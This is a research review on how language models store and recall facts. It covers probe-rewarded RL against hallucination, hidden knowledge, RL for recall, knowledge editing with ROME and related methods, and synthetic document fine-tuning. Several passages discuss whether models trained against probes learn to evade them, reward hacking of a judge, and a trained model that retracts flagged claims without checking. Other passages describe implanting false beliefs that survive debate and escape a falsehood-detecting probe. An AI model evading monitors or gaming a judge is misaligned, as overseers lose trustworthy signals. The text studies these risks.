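The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so training did not reduce false claims by making answers shorter, as it often does. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the new answers are unlikely to be much vaguer.

This is a much better result than the fall from 63 claims to 10 in Mistral's biographies after training on probe-filtered text, although the reduction in false claims is far smaller. The trained model does not necessarily state 1.8 more true facts per answer, because Gemini leaves some claims unsettled and the published counts don't show how many of the new claims are unsettled.

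Prasad and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how much training changed the model's token probabilities. By their published averages, the change was 31% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones in the original model's text, and 24% larger in the trained model's text, though in their discussion they put the difference at 10–20%. They take this as a sign that training changed mainly the claims it should have changed. But the model is probably also least certain about unsupported claims, and uncertain predictions may be easier to change. Training for an unrelated purpose might produce the same pattern, and the study has no such control.

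General benchmarks show no sign that the model gained knowledge. Nine of the ten scores moved by a point or less. The other, on MMLU, the broadest test of factual knowledge in the set, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

### Better corrections, and a lost option

When the monitor correctly flagged a false claim in an ordinary answer, the original model successfully corrected it 4% of the time and the trained model 17%. Using the probes to pick the best of 256 responses from the original model raised its rate only to 14%.

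Training probably did not teach the model the facts in these corrections, because the test prompts were separate from the training prompts and the reward was only a score for each passage. The model may have become better at recalling facts it already knew, since reinforcement learning seems to improve recall in simpler question-answering tests. Or it may have learned to do the task properly. In the data collected before training, 73% of its corrections failed to address the core error, for example by changing the wrong detail. A model that learns to identify the error will succeed more often even if it recalls no more than before.

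Prasad and colleagues did not test whether new facts became recallable. They could have turned each successful correction into a short question and asked it many times of both the original model and the trained one. If the original model rarely answered correctly and the trained one usually did, recall would have improved. A completion test on the original model would then show whether its weights already held the fact.

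The trained model seems to have learned to retract flagged claims without checking them. When asked to reconsider true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, the original model kept 37% of them and the trained model kept none. This is because training never rewarded the model for keeping a claim. When the monitor is usually right, the model loses only about one true claim per answer this way, but a retraction is poor evidence that the model represents the claim as false.

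In about 3% of answers with insertions, retractions derailed the text. In one, the model corrected a detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case. Later it wrote that it was not familiar with any such case, then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written. The weights did not change between the two passages, so only the model's tendency to assert the facts can have changed.

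### Information missing from the model's written grades

Choosing responses by the probes' scores also yielded better responses than choosing them by the model's written grades. For each flagged claim, Prasad and colleagues drew 256 responses from the original model. They chose between correction and retraction by majority vote, then took the response with the highest score. In one version the scores came from the probes, and in the other Gemma graded each response from 1 to 10.

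| Method of selection | Corrected (%) | Retracted (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, no selection | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Best of 256, Gemma's written grades | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Best of 256, probes | 14 | 20 | 34 |

The gap is nearly 13 points by these counts, and nearly 15 according to the paper's text. Both methods used Gemma to choose from the same responses, but the probes used its activations and the grades used its written output. The activations therefore seem to contain information about which responses are right that does not appear in the written grades. An earlier attempt to use the written grades as the RL reward made the model hallucinate more.

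The gap probably overstates how much Gemma fails to express, because the comparison favours the probes in two ways. The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma graded without training for the task. Gemma's written grades also use a ten-point scale, which leaves many ties among 256 responses, with no way to choose between them. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma on the same verdicts to grade in words, then rank responses by the probability of "Yes". Part of the probes' advantage could also come from the wording of successful corrections, which could be checked with a baseline that uses only the wording.

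Goodfire suggests two reasons why the model might have the information but not use it when it writes. It may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for facts from requests for fiction, and its internal checks on a fact may be poorly connected to the parts that produce the text. Neither explanation has been tested in this model, but the large effect of inserted corrections fits the first, since corrections show that accuracy matters.

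### Do the probes still work afterwards?

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, raise the general objection that a monitor may become unreliable once it is used as a training target. Prasad and colleagues guard against this mainly by having the probes score the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Training can't alter the copy, so the model can raise its reward only by writing different text. That text could still score well without being accurate, but Gemini's verdicts on the test answers show that successful corrections and retractions became more common. The higher rewards therefore largely reflect real improvement by Gemini's standard. However, Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so its mistakes could affect both the rewards and the verdicts. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of its verdicts and grades by hand.

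The probes also seem to work on the trained model's own activations, though the evidence is limited. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among 32 responses, 55% of the caught false claims ended in a successful correction or retraction, whether the activations came from the frozen copy or the trained model. But a single response from the trained model already succeeded 52% of the time, so a much weaker probe might have given a similar rate.

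The monitoring probes provide better evidence. On ordinary answers, they caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. The number of false claims they missed fell slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2 per answer. It should have risen if the model had learned to make false claims in a form that the probes miss.

Wehner and Fritz tested the objection more directly, using toxic language instead of false claims. They fitted linear probes to Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, and used them in two kinds of training. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic as a preference pair for DPO. This cut toxic replies from 23% to 14–15%. Training on pairs picked by an ordinary text classifier cut them to 11%.

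The second kind puts more pressure on the probe. The model trained on toxic comments with the loss

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (probe's estimate that the activations are toxic)

where λ is now the weight on the penalty. There is no frozen copy in this case, so the model can lower the penalty by changing its own activations. The penalty did little for behaviour, with toxic replies at 35% compared with 38% without it.

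After training, Wehner and Fritz measured how well the original probes still worked and fitted new ones to the changed model. The table gives AUROC, with ranges covering runs that used one probe and runs that used ten.

| Training | Probes used in training | Newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | – | 0.77 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by probes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
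| Supervised, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, with probe penalty | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |

The penalty made the original probes slightly less accurate, but newly trained ones recovered the signal. Training against a probe therefore did not remove the information the probe used. Surprisingly, the largest drop in probe accuracy came from DPO with the text classifier, which did not use a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. But they used only one random seed and describe their results as noisy, so the difference may not replicate.

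Toxicity is also an easy case because toxic words appear in the text, and any model that processes them will probably represent them somewhere. A false birthplace can be worded the same way as a true one, so a signal of falsehood could be easier to lose.

Prasad and colleagues stopped training after 360 steps, when the rate of successful corrections was still rising, and they accept that more optimization could change the result. In a longer run, they could compare the probes' scores with fresh fact-checks at regular intervals. If the scores kept rising after the accuracy measured by the fact-checks had levelled off, the model would be learning to raise the probes' scores without becoming more accurate.

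## Reinforcement learning that improves recall of facts it never taught

Goodfire's training made a model better at correcting its mistakes, but the experiment couldn't show whether the model recalled more facts or just did the task more competently. Short factual questions are better suited to separating the two because each has one answer, and researchers can remove from the test every fact that appears in the training data. Any gain in recall must then come from facts the model already stored but did not state. Several studies suggest that models hold many such facts.

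### Ranking an answer without producing it

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues look for hidden knowledge using K, the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its activations has a clearly higher average K than every score based only on its output probabilities.

One external score is the probability of the answer. Another is the probability of an affirmative reply when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. For the Volvo B58 bus, this second score was 0.980 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.926 for "Volvo", which are both correct. The wrong answers scored 0.980 ("BMW Group"), 0.941 ("BMW"), 0.245 ("BMW engines") and almost 0 ("Stellantis"). "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers, since a tie doesn't count, and "Volvo" scores higher than two. That makes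 five of the eight pairs, so K is 5/8, compared with 3/8 for answer probability and 8/8 for the probe.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because their answers are hard to guess. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe beat all three external scores they tried, for every model and every type of question. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external score's, so if that score ordered half the pairs correctly, the probe would order 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

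For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. This limits what better selection can achieve. Using the probe to pick the best sample raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but adding the missing right answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

### Could the probe supply the knowledge?

The probe is trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, so it might add information that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this by fitting it only to facts outside the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other. A linear probe fitted to other people's marriages can only learn how the model's activations differ between right and wrong answers, not whom a particular test subject married.

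They also trained the probe on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. Without this step, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which doesn't help rank candidate answers to that question.

These precautions deal well with knowledge of particular facts, but the probe may still have relied on how the answers were worded. The right answers in its training set all matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. The probe could have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries, which would favor the missing right answers because they came from the same database. A wording-only baseline like Garg's would measure this effect. Another limitation is that the study compares a trained score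 with untrained ones. These models probably have hidden knowledge, but the 40% estimate of its size is uncertain.

### Most errors of strong models are failures of recall

Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem by using only their completion test and no probe. They switch thinking off for the test because a model that thinks might work out a fact it doesn't store.

More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall facts that it encoded, and the share was larger in stronger models. Obscurity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

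Among facts that models could not recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of those that were encoded and only 5–15% of those that were not. This is consistent with thinking helping a model retrieve what it stores, but it is not conclusive, because encoded facts may also be easier to guess or infer. The source passage could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were meant to be hard to guess from it. The 95–98% figure for encoded facts may therefore be somewhat high, but the passage would have to make a great many answers guessable to reverse the overall result.

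### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Thinking is obviously useful in mathematics, but a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" requires no calculation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied such questions using three models whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights.

They measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of success on a question is

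pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models, often by more at high k, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so working through steps is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

Experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash point to two mechanisms. One is a **computational buffer**, in which extra tokens, whatever their content, give the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced the model's thoughts with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a set of hard questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. On the hard questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

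The other mechanism is **factual priming**, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thoughts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked better than meaningless text of similar length. In the Nepal example, a list of the first nine kings was enough for the model to name the tenth.

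Priming can also mislead the model. On the hard questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the thoughts was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which could explain part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared thoughts about the same question.

### Rewarding right answers to other questions

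Models recall more facts when they think before answering, even though their weights don't change. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL could change the weights so that a model recalls more without thinking. They trained three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to reply with just a short answer. A larger model judged each reply, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

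RL can teach a model new facts from its training questions, because rewarding a lucky guess reinforces the correct answer. The researchers therefore searched the training data for questions similar to each test question, and dropped the test question if any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. A test question could still share a person or an answer with a training question, as long as the two asked for different facts.

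The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in five is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If four are right, each right answer gets only +0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

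The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the three models.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT on reference answers | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO, reference answer over a common wrong one | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Repeated SFT on the model's own right answers | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| RL | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

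RL gave the largest gains on three of the four datasets. Larger models gained about as much. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Training on one dataset also improved results on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved. SimpleQA is so hard that the models rarely earned a reward on it.

On PopQA, SFT achieved about 80% of RL's gain. PopQA repeats a few kinds of question, such as a person's occupation, so a model can improve by learning which answers are common. Natural Questions has more varied questions, so gains there are better evidence of improved recall. SFT achieved only a tenth of RL's gain on that dataset.

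RL also changed which answers the models were most likely to give. Before RL, taking the most common of 32 answers barely improved on a model's single top answer, so making the models commit to their usual answers could not account for the 14-point gain.

### How much of the gain is wording?

A model can also score higher by phrasing answers in a form the judge accepts. Yang and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found none that accepted a wrong answer. They take this as evidence against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the judge.

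But the judge also rejected some right answers, and did so less often after training. People accepted 56 of 100 answers from before training and 64 of 100 from after, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. In this sample, 6 of the judge's 14 points of improvement came from fewer mistaken rejections. The sample is small and mixes two models and two datasets, so the true proportion could be quite different.

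Learning the expected format probably can't explain most of the gain. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, which should teach format especially well, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1–4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this small gain to how few rewards the model received under this rule.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, separate wording from recall more directly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA with thinking switched on. They scored its replies by exact match and by a looser method, in which another model extracted one answer from each reply and the scorer checked whether that answer contained the reference answer.

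| Test | Exact match (%), before → after | Extracted answer (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

About two-thirds of the exact-match gain on TriviaQA and Natural Questions disappears under the looser method. The remaining gain is statistically significant on every dataset except SimpleQA. It is largest on TriviaQA, where some of it may come from facts shared between training and test questions, which Ma and Hewitt did not filter out.

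The trained model's thoughts were slightly longer, at 107 tokens compared with 94 on TriviaQA, but did not look better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model wavered and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model went straight to the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling. Often the main change was that the trained model reached the right answer sooner.

### What converging pass@k curves mean

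Accuracy on a single answer can't distinguish a fact that a model rarely recalls from one that it doesn't store at all. Pass@k with a large k can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the chance of a right answer from 1% to 60% for one fact and from 0.01% to 60% for another.

| Starting chance | pass@1, before → after | pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% → 60% | 92% → 100% |
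| 0.01% | 0.01% → 60% | 3% → 100% |

The gain at k = 1 is almost the same for both facts. At k = 256, it has nearly vanished for the fact the model could already reach, but not for the other.

Yang and colleagues found that the untrained models, if sampled enough times, could usually reach the answers that training had made reliable. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the gap had narrowed substantially.

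RL was also more likely to fix a wrong answer if the model had often produced the right one before training. Yang and colleagues took the questions that a model had got wrong and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples from before training. RL fixed about 52% of the questions whose right answer had appeared 9–16 times, and about 84% of those whose right answer had appeared at least 65 times. It also fixed 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. Some of these could be lucky guesses. Others may be like the answers in *Inside-Out* that a probe ranked first although the model never produced them.

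### Why the hardest training questions help most

The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples, which made up about 18% of the training data. Yang and colleagues trained models on equal-sized subsets of different difficulty and compared each gain with the gain from the full data. Training only on the questions never answered correctly produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 70% for questions answered correctly 3–64 times and 31% for those answered correctly more often.

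This is possible because an answer that never appears in 128 samples may still have a small chance of appearing. If that chance is 0.5% per sample, the answer will be missing from all 128 about half the time. Training drew five samples per question in each of eight passes, and those 40 samples have an 18% chance of including at least one right answer even if the model does not improve along the way. Each rare right answer then gets a large advantage of +2. Easy questions often produce five right answers, which provide no training signal.

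Some of those successes must be lucky guesses that teach the model new facts. But learning those facts can't explain why the model gets better at answering test questions about other facts. The training must also have changed something more general about how the model retrieves answers.

### Fresh samples matter more than reference answers

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested the same idea more strictly. They counted how often each PopQA subject appeared near its answer in large collections of web text. They trained on facts with a count of zero and tested on facts with a high count, using only facts that the model had failed to give in three attempts. The two sets also involved different relations, so the model could not improve by learning, for example, which occupations are common.

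RL raised recall on the test facts from 0% to 10.1% in Qwen3-8B and to 7.1% in a 30-billion-parameter model. SFT on the same data reached only 1.0% and 0.6%. The 0% baseline is partly an effect of selection, since a model that fails three times might succeed on a fourth attempt. The low scores after SFT suggest that selection accounts for little of the gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are only a proxy for what the models saw in pre-training.

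They then varied the training method for Qwen3-8B to find out which part of RL mattered.

| Training | Test facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 1.0 |
| SFT on the model's own right answers, sampled once | 2.4 |
| The same, resampled for every batch | 9.6 |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 3.4 |
| GRPO, resampled every epoch | 7.7 |
| GRPO, resampled before every update | 10.1 |

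Resampling from the current model accounted for most of the gain. As the model improves, it produces right answers it could not produce before, and training can reinforce those too. Lowering the probability of wrong answers, which GRPO does and SFT doesn't, added almost nothing once the samples came from the current model.

Yang and colleagues disagree on this last point, because SFT on a model's own right answers did much worse than RL in their study. But they resampled only once per pass through the data, and Zhang and colleagues found that less frequent resampling weakens GRPO too. This may explain much of the disagreement. In both studies, reference answers worked poorly.

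Training on answers alone can even lower accuracy. In Ma and Hewitt's study, GPT-OSS-20B scored about 26% on TriviaQA after this training, down from 45.2% for the original model with thinking switched off. This may be partly due to the kind of forgetting seen after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. SFT on the model's own successful thoughts avoided this drop and reached 63.8%, compared with 70.0% for RL.

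### Copying another model's reasoning

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on multiple-choice questions about medical codes. The base model scored 22.1%. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on reasoning written by that stronger model, scored 37.5%. The ordinary assistant scored 37.9%, and a reasoning version scored 48.2%.

Zhang and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from the distilled model. In 80% of them, the model used phrases such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. They conclude that distillation copies the language of self-correction without the trial and error behind it. This is plausible, but the four versions differ in many ways besides RL, so the scores can't confirm it.

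Their prompting experiment is better evidence that ordinary assistants hold facts they don't use. Medical codes form a hierarchy, in which code 57.95 belongs to a group that belongs to a chapter. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to recall the levels in order raised its score from 54.1% to 71.7%. The same instruction raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, only from 77.8% to 79.2%. Because an instruction can't add facts to the weights, much of the original gap between the two models must have come from differences in how they used what they stored.

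### Questions change slightly more than statements

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. For each of 100 medical codes, they wrote a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15?") and a statement that included the answer. At every layer, they compared the base model's last-token activations with those of each post-trained version.

Representations of statements stayed closer to the base model's than representations of questions did. The average cosine similarity was 0.976 for statements and 0.966 for questions in the ordinary assistant, and 0.892 and 0.808 in the distilled model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its representations of facts intact.

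The sign of the difference fits better recall, but the evidence is weak. The gap is only 0.01, and Ying and colleagues found that raw cosine similarity poorly predicted whether directions were interchangeable. A statement also contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to retrieve it. Similar activations on a statement show that two models process the fact in similar ways, which they could do even if only one of them had stored it.

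### Is a fact reachable once in 256 tries known?

High pass@256 is poor evidence that a model stores a fact, because a model that gives the right answer once in 256 samples may have guessed. If a question has 50 plausible answers and the model chooses among them at random, at least one of 256 samples will be right 99.4% of the time. Looser measures are even weaker evidence. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found a match among Llama-3-8B's five most probable tokens for 57.9% of questions, compared with 17.2% for the top token alone, but they counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer as a match.

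This objection weakens the argument from converging curves, but not the argument from held-out facts. If the model gives 256 answers equal probability, picking out the right one takes eight bits of information (2⁸ = 256). RL on other questions provides almost none of that information beyond general lessons, such as which kinds of answer are common. If the right answer then becomes the most probable, most of the information that singles it out must already have been in the weights.

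Whether the model knew the fact before training depends on what counts as knowing. It did not answer the question correctly, but it may have internally ranked the right answer above wrong ones. Nobody has yet checked this for the facts that RL recovered. A good test would be to fit a probe before training and compare its rankings on the questions that RL later fixed with its rankings on those it didn't. A completion test before training would show more directly whether the facts were encoded, but none of the three RL studies ran one.

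The best explanation of the gains on held-out questions is that RL helped the models recall stored facts more reliably and did not add those facts to the weights. It also improved the wording of answers, and probably some guesses. The weights did change, but in a way that helped with many facts at once. The method needs the model to produce at least some right answers during training. On SimpleQA the models rarely did, and training did not improve their results.

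## Training meant to change stored facts

Reinforcement learning on short questions seems to help models recall facts they already store. Other methods try to change the stored facts themselves, which makes their results a useful comparison. Researchers usually test these methods with false claims, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. A model that comes to treat such a claim as true can't simply be recalling something it learned in pre-training.

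### Editing one association

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly to give it a new answer about one subject. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used a form of causal tracing that scrambles the subject's name with random noise, then restores the original activations at one place at a time. In GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, restoring the activations of the middle layers' feed-forward blocks at the last token of the name was the most effective way to recover the right answer.

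ROME therefore treats one of these blocks as an associative memory, as in the account of interference with old facts. Its weight matrix W turns a subject's key into a value, which carries facts about that subject. An edit has three steps:

1. Average the activations for "Space Needle" after various snippets of random text. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model name Paris as the location when the block outputs it. A penalty keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is roughly the same.
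3. Change W so that k* retrieves v*.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C is the sum of k kᵀ over the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added table is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction of the change made for the Space Needle:

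(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

In an invented example, the Space Needle has the key (2, 1), another landmark has (2, −1), and there are no other keys. Without C, the fraction would be 3 ÷ 5, so the other landmark would get 60% of the change. With C, which has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the fraction is 4/8 − 1/2 = 0. C⁻¹ gives less weight to the large first entry that both keys share. A real block handles far more subjects than its keys have entries, so some of the change still reaches other subjects.

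Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements to which GPT-2 XL initially assigned a low probability. The first two columns show the percentage of prompts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column shows the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the old answer remained more probable.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
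|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with small weight changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning made the model give the new answer for subjects it didn't apply to, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems, and its edits also affected open-ended text. After an edit that gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

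But the edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with landmark and city reversed, so changing both takes two edits. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* gives examples from informal tests, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave directions to the tower that passed the Colosseum. Yet it still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and in one case added that the tower was in Rome. An edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos worked whenever his name appeared, but the model gave Spanish as the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon".

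The edit therefore changes the weights and holds across different wordings, but it changes something closer to how the model responds to a name than to a fact about the world.

### Edits that revert

An edited model may return to its old answer even when the prompt names the subject. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They put one of three prefixes before the prompt whose answer had been edited: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing the old fact. For example, they might put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before "The President of the United States is" to test a model edited to answer "Donald Trump".

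The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit are later editing methods. The first two columns give scores on standard tests for the cases used with the Wikipedia prefix. The other columns give the percentage of cases in which the model returned to its old answer.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Reverts: summary | Reverts: repetition | Reverts: question |
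|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 94.9 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 94.1 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 83.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a model edited by ROME, MEMIT or an older method had already reverted, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in general. The results show that an edited model can score nearly perfectly on the standard tests and still revert. Xie and colleagues didn't use AlphaEdit to choose the cases, yet models edited with it reverted more often than those edited with ROME for two of the three prefixes.

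To find the cause of the reversal, Xie and colleagues compared activations with and without a prefix. In the early layers, the prefix made the new answer build up less strongly at the subject's last token. The old answer overtook it only in later layers, when certain attention heads added the old answer at the end of the prompt. In the model edited with ROME, switching off these heads cut the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore contribute to the reversal, but the old answer remained more probable even without them.

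Xie and colleagues take the heads' output as a sign that the original knowledge survives. But the prefixes name or describe the old answer, so a head that copies a name from earlier in the prompt could produce the same signal. A prefix about a third, unrelated answer would help separate the two explanations. If repeating "Angela Merkel" several times made the model name Merkel just as often, the reversals would reveal little about what the weights still store, though they would still show that the edited fact is easy to override.

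### Documents about an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) takes a very different approach to implanting a fact. Developers have a language model write thousands of documents set in a world where the fact is true, then train another model on them much as in pre-training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared SDF with prompting and editing, using 24 false facts of four kinds:

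- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

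For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens), including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For editing, they broke each invented world into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit.

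They then measured "belief depth", or how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pre-training. To test generality, they avoided asking about the fact directly. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A judge model decided whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and they excluded ambiguous responses.

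Robustness tests challenge the model on the false fact it was trained on. In one, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a text containing the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

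| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Mostly uses the fact | Mostly does not | Mostly uses the fact |
| Challenge and debate | Often gives it up | Performs poorly | Mostly keeps it, except egregious facts |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly reads it as true | Performs poorly | Mostly reads it as true |
| Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Detects it | Detects it | Misses the most plausible facts |

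Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) was the only method that did well on all the behavioural tests. Slocum and colleagues also used it to implant six false facts in Qwen3-32B, then had the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false facts. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes, but its answer was still the implanted 450°F.

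The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing, since methods like AlphaEdit change single associations, while the invented worlds were several paragraphs long. The tests of generality may also overstate how well SDF generalizes. The description used to generate each set of documents included possible consequences of the fact, so the model may have read about some of them in training instead of working them out.

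### Which false facts took hold

Plausible false facts were much easier to implant than egregious ones. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions predicted success fairly well, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

However, the high success rate for recent events is weak evidence. Llama often favoured the false versions even before SDF, because the true events were surprising and the false version was that they had not happened. The results for earlier events and subtle technical falsehoods are more informative because SDF had to overcome what the model had already learned.

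Training sometimes instilled egregiously false facts only partially. The model trained on the false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Whether such a model "knows" the law depends on the test, as it does for facts that a model ranks correctly internally but fails to state.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of training documents and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions quoted in them. False answers began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregious falsehoods required more. The credibility of the quoted sources made little difference.

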